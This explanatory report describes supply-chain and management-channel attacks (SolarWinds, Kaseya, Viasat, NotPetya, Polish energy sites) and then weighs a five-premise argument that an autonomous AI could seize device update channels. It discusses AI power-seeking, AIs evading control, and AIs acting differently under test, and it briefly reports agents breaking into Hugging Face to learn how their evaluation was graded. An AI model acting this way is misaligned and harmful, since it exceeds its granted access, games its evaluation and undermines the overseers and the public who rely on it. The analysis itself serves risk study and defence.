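Most people would approve of this use of a remote command. But the harvesters could not detect whether the command was sent because of a theft, because of a payment dispute, or by an intruder in the dealer's system. A harvester locked in July can cost a farmer much of a year's income, since grain left in the field too long spoils.

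### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On December 29, 2025, during cold, snowy weather, an attacker damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, also describes attacks that day on a manufacturer and on a heat and power plant with almost half a million customers. The investigators compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

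The attacker gained administrator access to equipment in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. These substations usually have no staff on site, and regional grid companies monitor and operate them through controllers. The attacker disabled many of these controllers, some by loading corrupted firmware and others by deleting files. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity.

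CERT Polska says in its full report that the attacker's level of access put electricity generation itself at risk. It adds that Poland's power system would have remained stable at the time even if all 30 farms had stopped.

At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the program meant to destroy the plant's data, and heating continued. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) disclosed that an attack on a second, smaller plant had shut down a steam turbine and its water treatment system. The operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and the 50,000 residents who depend on the plant kept their heat.

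CERT Polska found that the attacker's infrastructure largely matched that of a group known as Berserk Bear, among other names. The US government has linked this group to the FSB, Russia's security service. The group had long shown an interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly tied it to a destructive attack before.

The attacker installed the corrupted firmware through the controllers' own loading function, not through any maker's update channel, and worked one site at a time but had automated part of the work. Some of the controllers could check a firmware signature, but the check was off by default and no owner had turned it on. CERT Polska also notes that the industry commonly uses the same accounts and passwords at many sites. It could not establish whether that was the case here, because the attacker had erased the records. Where sites do share a password, it becomes an unplanned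 control point that nobody is likely to guard as closely as a signing key.

### Loss of monitoring, of a device and of supply

No customer in Poland is known to have lost electricity or heat, although news reports often describe all of these events as attacks on the power supply. An attack on connected equipment can cause three different harms: the operator may be unable to monitor a device, the device may stop working, or customers may lose the service it helps provide.

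Losing contact with a device is often harmless for a while. About 3.1 million British smart meters were not communicating with their suppliers in mid-2026, but the homes still had power, though someone had to read the meters. Thousands of German wind turbines also kept turning in 2022 after the attack on the satellite company Viasat cut their remote connection. The danger grows with time because an operator who cannot detect a fault or adjust a machine remotely has to send someone, and may not have enough staff if many sites lose contact at once.

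When a device stops working, its owner is affected first and has to repair or replace it. The effect on anyone else depends on what the device does and what can take its place. The Polish farms kept supplying electricity because it did not flow through the damaged controllers. A household whose inverter fails can usually buy electricity from the grid, but a cabin with no grid connection may lose power.

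A smart meter can cut off a customer's electricity without any fault, because disconnecting on command is one of its designed functions. The supplier can restore power with another command as long as it still controls the meter. A faulty update that leaves meters unable to communicate is worse, even if the power stays on at first, because technicians may have to visit every affected home.

If enough devices are compromised, the harm can spread to people whose own equipment is sound. A power grid must keep production and consumption balanced at every moment, and a sudden change in many inverters or meters disturbs that balance. Grid operators hold reserves for such disturbances, but a large enough one can exceed them. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, says the effects of attacks on connected energy equipment, including attacks through a maker's own updates, could range from local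 disruption to long blackouts.

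## How SolarWinds, Kaseya and Viasat were turned against their customers

The best-documented takeovers of control points happened at companies that supply software or internet service to other organizations. In 2020 an intruder hid code in updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software manages computer networks. A year later criminals used software from Kaseya, a Florida company, to encrypt the files of as many as 1,500 businesses. In February 2022 an attacker disconnected tens of thousands of modems from a satellite network owned by Viasat, an American internet provider. Much of what the public knows about these cases comes from the companies, which had reason to present their conduct favourably.

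### How SolarWinds signed an intruder's code

SolarWinds' Orion software monitors an organization's network and manages the equipment connected to it. US government agencies used it widely, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). Customers download Orion updates from SolarWinds and install them on their own servers.

An intruder had entered SolarWinds' network by January 2019 and spent at least nine months exploring it. In October 2019 the intruder added harmless code to an Orion release to test whether such a change would reach the finished product, and it did. Versions that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020 contained code that could open a backdoor into a customer's network. The intruder removed the malicious code from SolarWinds' systems in June, six months before anyone discovered the attack.

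This was a supply-chain compromise, an intrusion that reaches its victims through a supplier they trust. In a May 2021 account of its investigation, SolarWinds said that the intruder had placed a program in its build system and left the stored source code, which its engineers could review, unmodified. The program inserted the hidden code during the build, and SolarWinds then signed the finished file as usual.

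The SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, reports in *What You Need to Know About the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack* that the update came from SolarWinds' own servers and carried a valid signature. The institute did not believe that anyone had stolen the company's signing certificate. Customers' signature checks could not expose the tampering because the intruder had altered the update before SolarWinds signed it. In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), SolarWinds' new chief executive conceded that code-signing practices had "proven to be inadequate".

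Customers who installed updates promptly, as security experts advise, were the ones at risk. An organization still running a 2019 version of Orion would have avoided the hidden code but missed a year of security fixes.

### Recipients and victims of the SolarWinds update

SolarWinds notified roughly 33,000 Orion customers, according to SecurityWeek, and believed that fewer than 18,000 of them might have used an affected version. The 18,000 figure is an upper limit on how many organizations downloaded such a version, though news reports sometimes gave it as the number that the intruder had hacked.

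Some customers downloaded the update but never installed it. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where the hidden code could not contact the intruder. Among the remaining customers, a very small proportion had servers that exchanged messages with the intruder. SolarWinds estimated from a sample of internet records that the intruder had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the update.

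The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021) gives a slightly higher count of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The two counts may be compatible, because some victims of the same campaign did not use SolarWinds software, as Senator Mark Warner noted at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). SolarWinds had an interest in a low figure, but Microsoft, which could observe some of the intruder's activity in its own cloud service, had identified only about 60 victims.

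In these organizations, the intruder first stole employees' login credentials and used them to read email and documents. It then took different things from different victims. From FireEye, a security company, it took a set of tools for testing customers' defences.

Senator Marco Rubio told the Senate Intelligence Committee that everything known so far pointed to an intelligence operation. He agreed with the White House that a disruptive operation on this scale would have been far more serious, and said it could have caused "mass chaos". By Warner's account, the intruder had gained access to thousands of organizations. Offline servers and firewalls protected some customers, but the number of victims was small mainly because the intruder wanted only certain organizations.

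### How FireEye found the hidden code

FireEye discovered the code in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own systems. This was about nine months after the first affected release and almost two years after the intruder entered SolarWinds' network. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, testified that the company had assigned almost 100 people to the investigation, most of them with long experience of such work.

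The earliest trace of the intruder led to an Orion server. The update on it contained 18,000 files, including 3,500 programs. Investigators had to convert the programs back into more than a million lines of low-level instructions to find out what they did. Mandia said that an update was the last place anyone would look for an intrusion, and that FireEye looked there only after exhausting every other lead.

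Few Orion customers could have carried out a search like this. SolarWinds later identified two earlier customer reports that may have been related to the hidden code. It had investigated one with the customer and two outside security companies, and none of them found the cause.

SolarWinds learned of the attack on December 12, and FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) made it public the next day. SolarWinds released fixed versions of Orion within about three days. Other companies found and activated a "kill switch" that disabled the hidden code.

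Repairing Orion did not remove an intruder who could already log in as an employee. Each of the nine federal agencies had to search its network and then get an independent review to confirm that the intruder was gone. According to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021), most had finished by March 12, 2021, and the others had until the end of the month.

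SolarWinds also revoked its old signing certificate and obtained a new one, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. This distinguished newly signed files from old ones, but it would not have prevented the original attack. By May 2021 SolarWinds had addressed the cause more directly by building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results, a technique related to reproducible builds. An intruder would now have to make the same change in all three environments to go undetected.

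### Ransomware sent through Kaseya's management software

Small businesses such as dentists' offices and restaurants often pay an outside firm to look after their computers. Many of these firms use a Kaseya program called VSA, which lets a technician install software or run commands on many computers from one server. That server is a control point for the computers of all the firm's clients.

On July 2, 2021, criminals exploited flaws in VSA to take over some of these servers, then used VSA's ordinary functions to install ransomware on clients' computers. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details* reports no evidence that anyone had altered VSA's code. The clients' computers ran the ransomware because it came from a server whose instructions they normally followed.

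The damage was visible at once. Customers reported strange behaviour on their computers to Kaseya, which says it received its first alert at about 2 p.m. and shut down access to the software within an hour. Kaseya could do this only for the VSA servers it ran for customers. The criminals had attacked customers who ran their own servers, and Kaseya had to ask those customers to switch them off.

Most of them did so over the weekend. DIVD, a Dutch group that looks for security flaws and reports them to software makers, counted the VSA servers it could reach over the internet. Its *Kaseya Case Update 2* (2021) shows that the number fell from more than 2,200 to fewer than 140 in 48 hours.

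The attack directly compromised fewer than 60 of Kaseya's more than 35,000 customers. Through them it reached between 800 and 1,500 other businesses, according to Kaseya (2021). Kaseya estimated that its customers managed the computers of at least 800,000 businesses, so the attack reached at most about 0.2 percent of them. Kaseya credited its quick response. The shutdown probably did help, but it is hard to know how many more servers the criminals would have attacked without it.

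The number of businesses affected is also a poor guide to the number of computers affected. Dark Reading's *Kaseya Releases Security Patch as Companies Continue to Recover* reports that the ransomware encrypted about 600 systems at Virginia Tech, a university that managed only its own computers. Hoppenbrouwers Techniek, a Dutch technology company, thought 1,500 to 2,000 of its systems had probably been affected.

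DIVD warned Kaseya about seven flaws in early April, according to CRN's *Kaseya Was Warned In April Of Vulnerability Exploited By REvil Gang*. The criminals used at least one of them almost three months later, in an attack that was over in a day.

### Kaseya's recovery and the FBI's key

The shutdown also disrupted customers the criminals had not attacked. Kaseya released a repaired version of VSA on July 11 and finished restoring its own servers early the next morning, according to Kaseya's *Important Notice August 4th, 2021* (2021). For nine days, firms that relied on those servers had to manage their clients' computers another way.

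Businesses with encrypted files could rebuild their systems if they had backups. On July 21 Kaseya obtained a key that could decrypt every victim's files. The company said the key came from a third party and that it had paid no ransom, directly or through anyone else.

The FBI had reportedly held such a key for nearly three weeks while it planned an operation against the criminals. The House Oversight Committee (2021) asked the bureau why it had waited, since the delay might have cost victims, including schools and hospitals, millions of dollars. Bryan Vorndran, an FBI official, defended the decision at a later hearing. Cybersecurity Dive reports that he compared it to choosing a slower treatment that eradicates a disease over a quicker but less effective one. The key was of little use to a small business that had already spent two weeks rebuilding its records.

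Polish authorities arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a 22-year-old Ukrainian, in October 2021. The Justice Department announced the charges in *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya*. An American court later sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison for his part in more than 2,500 ransomware attacks and ordered him to pay victims over $16 million, according to the department's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*.

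### How an attacker disconnected Viasat's modems

Viasat's KA-SAT network provides satellite internet to more than 100,000 customers in Europe and the Middle East, each with a modem that communicates with the satellite. Viasat bought the business from the French company Eutelsat in 2021, but a Eutelsat subsidiary, Skylogic, still ran the ground equipment.

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attacker sent damaging commands to many of these modems. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says the attacker had gained access to the part of the network that operators use to manage it. The commands were of a legitimate kind, and the modems carried them out, overwriting data they needed to join the network.

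Viasat and Skylogic noticed the attack as it happened. Soon after 3 a.m. UTC, modems in Ukraine began to flood the network with traffic, making it hard for other modems to stay connected. Starting at about 4:15 a.m., the operators saw large numbers of modems across much of Europe drop off the network over about 45 minutes, including most of those that had been active in Ukraine.

Mark Colaluca, Viasat's security chief, later put the total at 40,000 to 45,000 modems, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. He said the attacker had entered through a management centre in Turin at about 5 p.m. the day before. The mass disconnection thus came roughly twelve hours after the first known login. The attacker had probably prepared for longer, since Colaluca said parts of the operation showed a deep understanding of the network.

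Colaluca's account conflicts on one important point with Viasat's 2022 report, which said the company had so far found no evidence that the attacker had used its normal process for distributing software. In 2023 Colaluca said the attacker had reached a server that delivered software updates to the modems and used it to send them malware. The summary of another Viasat talk that month, DEF CON's *Defending KA-SAT* (2023), also mentions malware on the modems.

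The later account may reflect a longer investigation. Both accounts could also be accurate if the attacker used the update server to deliver a program but bypassed the usual steps for installing firmware. The safest description of the incident is therefore a misuse of management authority that may have included part of the update channel.

### Replacing the modems and reconnecting the wind turbines

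The commands did not physically damage the modems, and a factory reset could restore them. Viasat repaired some with over-the-air updates. Others could not connect to receive one, and Viasat decided that sending new modems was quickest. By March 30 it had shipped nearly 30,000 to its distributors, and thousands of the old modems never came back into service.

Viasat's reliance on distributors in Europe slowed the repair, because the company usually had no direct contact with the people who used its service. The attacker also slowed it by keeping up the flood of traffic, which prevented customers from getting their modems back online, and later by targeting particular modems to keep them disconnected. According to Steinbrecher in *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, attempts to interfere with the service were continuing at the end of March. Viasat eventually moved the service to new infrastructure.

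US and European officials said that Russia had carried out the attack to disrupt the communications of Ukraine's government and military. The attack also cut the remote connection that the manufacturer Enercon used to monitor and control 5,800 of its wind turbines in Germany. The turbines continued to produce electricity in automatic mode, so The Record's statement that they malfunctioned is too strong.

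Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service. A supplier may therefore not know in advance what losing its devices would disrupt. An attacker may not know either, and nothing suggests that Viasat's attacker intended to affect German electricity.

### NotPetya and the cost of an update that spread

An attack on Ukraine in 2017 did far more damage than any of these. Russian military intelligence officers compromised the update channel of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many companies used to file taxes. On June 27 they used it to deliver NotPetya, malware that made computers unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files.

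Unlike the SolarWinds intruder, who chose which customers to enter, NotPetya spread automatically from computer to computer, so a multinational that ran M.E.Doc in a single Ukrainian office could lose computers around the world. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian officers with this and other attacks, and said that three of NotPetya's victims had together lost nearly $1 billion.

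M.E.Doc's customer count was therefore a poor guide to the harm its update channel could do. The same may be true of a maker of connected devices, if its update can spread from the devices to other equipment on their owners' networks.

### Which control point failed in each case

SolarWinds and NotPetya were strictly update compromises, because the harmful code reached customers in a supplier's update. At Kaseya, the criminals took over servers that managed other computers and did not need to change Kaseya's own software. The Viasat attack resembles Kaseya's more than SolarWinds', though the update server's role is uncertain. The last column of the table is a judgement about what would have helped, since the attacks can't be rerun with better defences.

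| Case | Point taken | Signatures | Reach | Physical effect | Safeguard that would have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build system | Valid, because SolarWinds signed the altered file | Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it; fewer than 100 hacked, by the company's estimate | None known | Checking the finished file against the source code |
| Kaseya, 2021 | Management servers that customers ran | No protection, because a trusted server delivered the ransomware | Fewer than 60 customers and up to 1,500 businesses downstream | No known damage to equipment | Faster repair of reported flaws; a second approval for mass installations |
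| Viasat, 2022 | Management network, possibly including an update server | No protection, because the modems accepted the commands | 40,000 to 45,000 modems | Modems replaced; remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines lost | Stronger separation of the management network; a command limit |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Update channel of an accounting program | Unclear | Companies in many countries, including some that used the program in only one office | Port terminals and factories stopped | Better protection of the update servers; barriers between parts of customers' networks |

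Stricter signature checks would have done little for the customers of SolarWinds, Kaseya or Viasat. SolarWinds signed the harmful file itself, while the attackers of Kaseya and Viasat worked through systems that the devices already trusted, as Stryker's attackers also appear to have done. If a company protects its signing key but lets one administrator's login control the whole fleet, the login is an easier way in. Signatures also don't stop honest mistakes, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024.

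A command limit might have helped Viasat a good deal, because its operators could see the modems disappearing but had only about 45 minutes to understand why and respond. In a similar attack on British smart meters, the DCC's cap on disconnection commands would give its staff more time. Such a limit would have made little difference at SolarWinds, where the intruder could wait months and wanted to enter only a few networks.

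How quickly people noticed depended mostly on what the attackers wanted. The Kaseya attackers had to reveal themselves to collect a ransom, and Viasat customers could see that their modems were offline. The SolarWinds intruder wanted to read email unnoticed and did so for most of a year, even though many of the victims were technology companies. Other compromised update channels may therefore remain undiscovered, and the known cases probably over-represent attackers who were conspicuous or unlucky.

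People planned and ran all four operations, with very different amounts of effort. The White House believed the SolarWinds operation took months to plan and carry out. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his company's analysts had concluded that at least 1,000 skilled engineers worked on it. That figure is a rough inference from what the intruder left behind, and it may include work on other parts of the campaign. Colaluca said that part of the Viasat attack did not take much sophistication, because the attacker relied on tools already in the network, and that a few extra precautions would probably have mitigated it.

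## The argument that an autonomous AI could take over an update channel

Some researchers think an autonomous AI could one day carry out attacks like those on SolarWinds, Kaseya and Viasat without anyone telling it to. For update channels, the concern comes down to five premises:

1. Some update channels and command systems give one holder power over many physical devices.
2. That power depends on keys, accounts and people that an outsider can reach.
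3. An autonomous AI could obtain the power.
4. An autonomous AI might try to.
5. People would not stop it, or recover from what it did, in time to prevent serious harm.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true of the same channel at the same time. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. Nobody has measured the real chances, but this is how a person can find every premise plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely.

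The conclusion also has a modest version, that an AI could do serious harm through one maker's fleet, and an ambitious one, that an AI could use such fleets to take power away from people in general. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI, and its *Why an AI takeover could be very likely* defends a broad form of the ambitious version. It argues that a superintelligence will probably exist soon, that some copy of it will attempt a takeover, that the attempt will probably succeed, and that the result will be permanent. The modest version requires neither a superintelligence nor a permanent result.

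### Elon Musk's warning about a hacked fleet

In July 2017 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island that one of the biggest concerns for autonomous vehicles was "somebody achieving a fleet-wide hack", according to SC Media's *Elon Musk*. He imagined a prankster sending every self-driving Tesla in the United States to Rhode Island, which he said would be the end of the company. He called preventing such a hack "my top concern from a security standpoint", according to Highways Magazine's *Musk fears a fleet-wide hack of driverless vehicles* (2017). One remedy he suggested was to let a passenger stop the car at any time, according to WonderHowTo's *Today's Top News*.

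Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack* reported that a well-meaning hacker had exploited flaws in Tesla's servers and gained control over the company's entire fleet. Self-driving cars make such a takeover more dangerous, because whoever controls them can move them with no driver present.

Musk told the same governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*). The hacker in his example was a person, so that example was not a warning about AI. His remarks support the first two premises but do not address the other three.

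### Four kinds of actor

Discussions of this subject often mix up four cases. They differ in who chose the goal and how the actor gained authority over the fleet, so different people could stop each one.

| Actor | Who chose the goal | Source of authority over the fleet | Who might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI acting on its own | No person | Intrusion or deception | The maker; the AI's developer, if it still controls the computers the AI runs on |
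| A person using an AI | That person | Intrusion or deception, with the AI doing some of the work | The maker; the police; the AI's developer, if the person uses its service |
| An AI that the maker already employs | The maker, although the AI may misread the goal or depart from it | The maker granted it | The maker, by withdrawing the AI's access |
| A state compelling a maker | The state | A law, a court order or a threat | A court; the maker, if it is able to refuse |

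How much each premise matters depends on the case. When a person uses an AI to attack, it doesn't matter whether the AI would want to, because the person supplies the motive. An AI that a maker employs to prepare or release updates may not need to break in. A state doesn't need an AI to compel a maker, as the FBI's 2016 demand for Apple's signature showed.

The third case may be growing quickly. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) cites a survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter of them used AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The survey did not cover update channels specifically, so it is unclear how many makers have given an AI authority over one.

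One case can also turn into another. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) discusses AI weapons that a state builds to attack computer networks and then loses control of. Such a weapon starts as a tool and becomes an AI acting on its own, perhaps still pursuing the goal the state gave it.

Telling the actors apart during an attack would be hard, and a mistake could be dangerous. RAND explored this in a 2025 exercise played by four groups, 50 people in all. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the players as a mix of analysts and current and former US officials, who took the roles of the president's senior security advisers. They had to respond to a simulated cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They learned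 only in the second half that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If an AI had acted alone, they wanted China's help to contain it. They did not think the United States could do both, so several players favoured steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

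### Authority over devices and authority over society

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, which Ford's February 2026 recall and the Viasat attack both support. People disagree about how useful this kind of power is.

One objection is that control over devices does not give anyone the power to rule a society. Someone who seized a carmaker's update channel might be able to stop a great many cars, which may cause a disaster, but the police and the army would still take orders from the government, and people would still obey the law.

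RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined a more extreme outcome, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

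The team concluded that causing extinction would be "immensely challenging" for an AI, though not impossible. An AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of these four were missing. An update channel could provide at most part of the control over physical systems.

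This is good evidence against the idea that seizing a few fleets could end humanity, but much weaker evidence against the modest conclusion, because an attack can be terrible even if almost everyone survives. In its summary of the RAND report, the technology news site The Sociable writes that AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to and gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. An aggressor also doesn't have to kill most of a population to control it, since governments have surrendered after losing a small fraction of their people.

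An AI that controlled a fleet's update channel might try to rule by threatening to use it. Dubber and Lazar point out that states already attack or threaten critical infrastructure because the disruption gives them a means of coercion. But the AI could sustain its threat only while the channel still worked. Once the maker knew that someone else had control, it could try to take its servers offline, and it would have more time to do so the longer the demands continued.

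Another objection is that makers' networks differ. Access to one carmaker's channel gives no access to another's, so an attacker who wanted many fleets would have to repeat much of the work for each. This is a considerable obstacle for human attackers, who are few and get tired, but it may be a smaller one for an AI, since many copies can work at once. Makers also share suppliers, as Yutong does for its update platform. Differences between makers therefore offer some protection, but probably less than one would expect from the number of brands.

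### Whether an AI could obtain control

Plenty of past attacks support the second premise. Intruders have reached a build system at SolarWinds, management servers at Kaseya's customers and an administrator's tools at Stryker. But the defence failed in all these cases, and successful defences rarely make the news. When the FBI wanted software that only Apple could sign, it went to court, which suggests that some signing keys are hard to reach by other means.

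Access to a system may also be short-lived. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) observes that a cyber weapon works well only until people notice it and repair the flaw it uses. The skill to make new weapons lasts, according to the paper, but until now only the best-resourced attackers have had it. AI agents could spread that skill widely. An attacker that can find a new way in whenever the old one closes would make the second premise true of more channels, and for longer.

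Dubber and Lazar make the most detailed case for the third premise. They divide a cyberattack into the seven stages that security specialists commonly use, and argue that in 2025 specialized AI tools could already complete all but the last with little or no help. In the last stage the attacker carries out the mission, which requires judgement about an unfamiliar network. They acknowledge that no reliable system for directing a whole operation existed yet, and that there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyberweapon. They believed the remaining work was mostly combining existing parts, a far easier problem than building a superintelligence.

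Dubber and Lazar consider the objection that such a system would be too fragile, because AI models make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions and defenders can deliberately mislead them. They reply that computer networks are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield, because messages follow published formats. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya, two very small programs that could not adapt, caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017.

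The reply is only partly convincing. WannaCry and NotPetya show that crude software can do great damage, but neither took lasting control of anything. Controlling an update channel well enough to direct a fleet is more delicate. The Viasat and SolarWinds attackers each needed detailed knowledge of one company's systems, and much of that knowledge is not public.

Another possible objection is that a capable AI model is too large to copy itself around the internet unnoticed. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of well-known companies without timely detection. They concede that a model spread over distant computers would run slowly and have trouble coordinating its parts. The size objection matters less for an update channel than for the global outbreak they have in mind, because an AI could misuse a maker's systems while running on its developer's own computers.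 The developer could then switch it off, however.

Events since 2025 have strengthened the third premise. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for doubting dramatic predictions about AI, compared it to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) and rejected treating it like a separate species. But in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. They now think agents might soon make widespread attacks possible, and that the evidence justifies urgent action. Because they were sceptics, their admission carries more weight than another warning from people who were already worried.

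### Whether an AI would try

AI scientists disagree most about motives and control. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, describes "profound disagreements" among them over whether people could dangerously lose control of a powerful AI. He takes the possibility seriously and is particularly concerned about systems that can act in the world without anyone checking whether their actions are acceptable.

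An AI with no hostility toward anyone might still try to seize a control point if it found that more access, computing power or electricity would help it achieve an ordinary goal. Jackson lists AI systems that disrupt infrastructure to secure more power for themselves among the possibilities that researchers are studying. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the AI company Hugging Face simply to find out how the evaluation graded them.

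However, an AI depends on the systems it might disrupt. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) note that AI needs data centres, the electricity and water to run them, and telecommunications. An AI that caused a long blackout could shut itself down, and it could not repair a power line without people or capable robots. Vermeer similarly lists an AI's ability to survive without human support among the conditions for it to cause human extinction.

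This is a strong reason to doubt that a far-sighted AI would wreck a national grid while it still needed one, but a weaker reason to doubt smaller attacks, since an AI running in one country loses nothing when cars stop in another. The argument also assumes that the AI plans ahead and cares about its own survival, and an AI with a narrow task might do neither. A military AI might have orders to attack infrastructure, and Dubber and Lazar suggest that some states will want an AI that retaliates automatically after the state has been cut off or destroyed.

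Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the common assumption in AI safety that an AI outside human control is catastrophic in itself, and prefer to identify particular dangers and defend against each one. They count cyberattacks as an urgent danger because an AI agent can carry them out autonomously, and they would spend additional money on restricting what agents can do rather than on giving them better goals. On that view, a maker needs to ensure that an AI's attempt to take over its update channel would fail, even if it does not know whether an AI would try.

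### Whether people could stop it in time

RAND's exercise gives some support to the fifth premise. The players wanted to shut down the machines that posed the greatest risk and leave the rest running, but they judged the government poorly equipped to do so. The government would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if AI agents had spread as widely as the scenario described.

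That last judgement is less alarming than it sounds, because the scenario assumed the spread from the start. The exercise is better evidence of how unprepared officials feel than of how far a real AI would get. Some players suggested building shutdown switches into machines, but others raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that could stop many makers' machines would also be a new control point, and it would reach more machines than any one maker's update channel.

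The best objection to the fifth premise is that physical effects are visible. Email theft can go unnoticed because the original stays in place, but drivers notice at once when their cars stop, and the maker, the regulator and the police soon hear about it. Kaseya's customers switched off most of the exposed servers within two days. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that warnings also come early. The agents in the 2026 incidents were bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm, yet the public reaction was fierce.

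Detecting an attack helps only if defenders have time to respond. Viasat's operators saw the modems disconnecting but could not react quickly enough. An intruder can also stay quiet until the moment it uses the channel, as the SolarWinds intruder did. Later AI agents may also be harder to catch than early ones were. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace human workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in and reverse a mistake.

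People who disagree about the danger often agree about how to respond to it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed at which people and organizations change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want society to rely on making every model safe. They call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks.

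Dubber and Lazar, who think a catastrophe is a credible prospect, want water and energy systems that local staff can run by hand when the network fails. They admit that this is old advice and that operators have often ignored it because of the cost. Other researchers at RAND put more emphasis on what happens before an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges governments and AI developers to build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start.

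Dubber and Lazar doubt that an international ban on AI cyber weapons would be enough. Such weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones, states can deny having them, and inspectors would struggle to verify them. Unlike uranium, code also spreads once it leaks. These are good reasons not to rely on a ban alone, but even an imperfect agreement might discourage some states from deploying weapons they had not fully tested.

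### Human attackers as the nearer danger

Another objection is that the argument, even if it is right, directs attention to the wrong place. Spies, criminals and soldiers have already misused control points, and they do not need a more capable AI to do it again. Jackson adds that debate about AI concentrates on the extremes of abundance and extinction. He expects a large number of incidents in between, costing millions to billions of dollars, many of them accidents or deliberate misuse by people.

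For most makers, this objection is probably right about priorities. It is a weaker reason to ignore autonomous AI, because many of the same safeguards work against both human attackers and AI. For example, requiring a second approval for a mass command slows down either one if it has a stolen password.

One important exception is deterrence. Fear of punishment restrains some people, and the long prison sentence for one of the Kaseya attackers may discourage others, but nobody knows how to deter an AI in this way. The other exception is an AI that the maker already uses. Defences against outsiders may do little to restrain it, and if the maker lets one copy of the AI prepare an update and another copy approve it, the approval may not be an independent check.

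### Which premises evidence can test

The first two premises are factual claims about particular channels. Recall filings already establish the first for several carmakers, and a test like Ruter's can establish it for a single model of bus. Makers can check the second by hiring specialists to try to break in. The answer for one maker is weak evidence about another, and any maker's answer can change whenever it changes its software or staff.

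Researchers can test the third premise by giving an AI an isolated copy of a maker's systems and seeing how far it gets. A success would be more informative than a failure, because the next model might succeed and because a copy may be easier or harder to enter than the original. Researchers can test the fifth premise by measuring how long people take, in drills and real incidents, to notice a harmful update, stop it and repair the devices. Part of that premise will remain a matter of judgement, since people disagree about how much harm is serious.

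The fourth premise is the hardest to settle. Researchers can observe whether AI systems seek access that nobody gave them, but an AI may behave differently when it recognizes a test. If an AI tried, unprompted, to take over a maker's update channel, that would confirm the premise for that system. Years without such an attempt would be reassuring, but a later model with different training could still make one.

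## What AI systems have done with software distribution so far

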